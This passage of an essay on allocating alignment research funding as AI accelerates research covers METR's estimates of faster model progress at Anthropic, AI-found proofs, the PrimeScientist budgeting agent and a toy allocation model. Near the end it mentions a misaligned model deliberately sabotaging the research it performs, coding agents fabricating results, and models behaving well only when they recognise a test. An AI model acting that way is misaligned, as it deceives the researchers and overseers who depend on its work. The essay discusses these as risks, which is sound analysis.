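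Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same problems, so the choice of model doesn't explain them.

If newer agents behave similarly, paying for many of them won't necessarily produce broad research. A funder could assign a separate agent to each idea and prevent it from switching to another, but somebody would still have to check that each idea got a fair test. Otherwise the funder might end up with 200 rejected ideas and wrongly conclude that alignment research has very few promising ones.

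### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI can speed up research a lot without being able to run a whole project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in autumn 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and reviewing internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details of the estimate:

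| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate when the data include other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli also questions the 80% share. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that growth in computing power separately reduces AI's share to less than half.

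Doubling the pace of AI progress is mostly bad for alignment unless alignment research speeds up too. A dangerous system that was three years away would then be 18 months away. A research direction that needs two years of sequential work would finish too late unless AI labour also shortened its steps by a quarter. Teixeira makes this point about relative speed.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. The data also covered models that Anthropic hadn't released, which supports Ruthenis's concern about access. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

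*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that measures a narrower effect more cleanly. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up from the better model alone. The task had an obvious score, the program's running time.

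### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, AI systems have done much harder work than anything in the Epoch and Kirgis tests. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version that a computer could check was ready the next day. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which calculations are hard even to approximate. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that this proof introduces a completely new construction.

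*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. The previous record for a whole year was four.

AI may do best when it can find out for certain whether an idea works. That may be a better explanation than saying that AI can carry out research but can't have original ideas, which is too simple. A proof checker rejects every flawed proof, so a system can try thousands of approaches without an expert having to read the failures. Nobody has a checker like that for the claim that a model will behave well when it is more capable than its supervisors.

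The proofs still matter for alignment theory. If a direction depends on proving a precisely stated theorem, a funder should no longer assume that the proof will take people years. The funder could back more theoretical directions at once and quickly drop those whose central conjecture turns out to be false. Researchers would still have to choose theorems whose assumptions apply to real AI systems.

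### An AI system that budgets its own research

Automated researchers also have to choose between breadth and depth, because they can think of more experiments than they have the resources to run. *PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this choice explicitly. One AI agent writes research plans, and another carries them out by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Both use the same budget of 1.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

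The system keeps its plans in a tree and selects one at each step. If the plan is untested, the second agent runs it. Otherwise, the first agent studies the plan's result and adds up to three alternatives. Selecting a plan therefore also determines whether the next tokens go to planning or testing.

The system is more likely to select branches that have scored well, and this preference gets stronger as the budget runs out. A branch with an average score of Q gets a weight of

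Q^α, where α = 1/r, up to a maximum of 10

and r is the share of the budget that remains. (For untested plans, the planning agent's own estimate helps to set the weight.) If one tested branch has scored twice as well as the only other, the formula gives the following chances of choosing it.

| Budget left | α | Chance of choosing the better branch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 80% |
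| 25% | 4 | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 99.9% |

The system therefore explores widely at first and concentrates near the end. This fits the bandit models, in which exploration is worth less when there is less time left to use the results.

Yu and colleagues compared it with AutoResearch, which follows a single line of work. AutoResearch changes a program, tests it, and keeps the change only if the score improves. Both systems used GPT-5 and had the same token budget.

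| Tasks | Average score, PrimeScientist | Average score, AutoResearch | Attempts, PrimeScientist | Attempts, AutoResearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks rediscovering published AI findings | 0.774 | 0.702 | 13.3 | 27.0 |
| 8 programming tasks | 0.482 | 0.443 | 10.0 | 17.5 |

The improvement is less impressive than these averages suggest, because each comparison used only one run per task. Leaving out the rediscovery task with the biggest gain narrows the gap to 0.753 versus 0.727. The whole advantage on the programming tasks comes from one task on which AutoResearch scored zero. Some of the published findings were also years old, so they could have been in the model's training data.

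PrimeScientist saved attempts more consistently, using fewer on all twelve rediscovery tasks. It didn't save tokens, because it spent 38% of them on planning. The extra planning is worthwhile when each attempt is an expensive training run, but much less so when attempts are cheap.

Planning may also be a poor use of a small budget. On one database task, run with a smaller model, AutoResearch scored 0.52 and PrimeScientist 0.42 with 250,000 tokens. With one million tokens, PrimeScientist scored 0.57 and AutoResearch 0.54. Two other tasks showed no such pattern, so this is only weak evidence that a researcher with very little time should pick a line of work and start.

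Yu and colleagues also tested whether adjusting exploration to the remaining budget helps. On six tasks, the adjusting version averaged 0.537. Versions with a fixed α scored 0.502 at α = 0, 0.452 at α = 3 and 0.507 at α = 10. Oddly, the intermediate setting did worst, but with only two or three runs per version, much of the difference could be chance.

A funder could copy PrimeScientist's basic schedule, but the system gets a score after every attempt, usually within minutes. If those scores were as unreliable as early results in alignment, it would often concentrate on a branch that was leading only by luck.

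### Alignment research with a score

The clearest successes in automated alignment research also involve a score. Kirgis and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which agents worked in parallel on training a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one. This setup stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents did better than a limited human comparison, measured by the stronger model's performance. A superintelligence's performance would be harder to measure on work that people can't judge.

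In August 2026, Anthropic found that automated researchers did no better when they started from human ideas. That finding also concerned well-understood alignment failures. For such problems, a funder may soon have little reason to pay people to propose fixes, because it can have AI systems try hundreds. It can then spend the money on better tests. No single score could measure answers to UK AISI's question about personas, and the agent produced one minor finding that interested the reviewers but no good answer.

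AI systems' success on scored tasks will probably attract more people and money to research directions that have such tasks. Training with a weaker supervisor is already one of the three techniques that Dung and Mai found to share almost all their weaknesses. A thousand agents improving those three techniques would greatly deepen the research on them but add very little protection against correlated failure.

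The AI agents doing the research are another weakness that the directions share. Suppose twelve directions each have a 10% chance of working, and the same AI model does the research on all of them. If there is a one-in-five chance that a flaw in the model ruins everything it works on, the chance of at least one success falls from 72% to 57%, and adding more directions could never raise it above 80%. The flaw might be poor judgement or deliberate sabotage by a misaligned model. Using models from several companies should help with sabotage but may help less with poor judgement, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly the same mistakes in the Kirgis study.

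The harder it is for people to check an AI system's research, the more they have to trust the system. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on open research problems, points out that a paper can look sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described. It cites an earlier study in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results on about 80% of tasks. Those agents are now old, but more capable ones could make errors that are harder to spot.

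Research directions are most likely to be neglected when people disagree about what success would look like. Examples include working out which dangers to expect from future systems, deciding whether a mathematical definition captures what people want, and finding out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. AI can help with parts of all three, but people can't run a thousand attempts and keep the best when they disagree about how to judge them.

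Whether this neglect matters depends on whether one success is enough. If a single checkable method could solve alignment, it would make sense to put almost everything into the work that AI speeds up most. But suppose developers need two pieces, one that a computer can score and one that people have to judge. The funder has 12 units, and without AI labour, x units solve a piece with probability 1 − e^(−x/4). AI labour makes each unit count ten times as much on the scored piece and has no effect on the other.

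| Units on the scored piece | Units on the judged piece | Chance of solving both, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 36% | 39% |
| 6 | 6 | 60% | 78% |
| 2 | 10 | 36% | 91% |

A funder that responds to AI's success by moving from an even split to 10 units on the scored piece lowers its chance of success from 60% to 39%, even though it has much more labour. It should instead let AI do most of the work that a computer can score, and put its people and most of its money into the work that still needs judgement.
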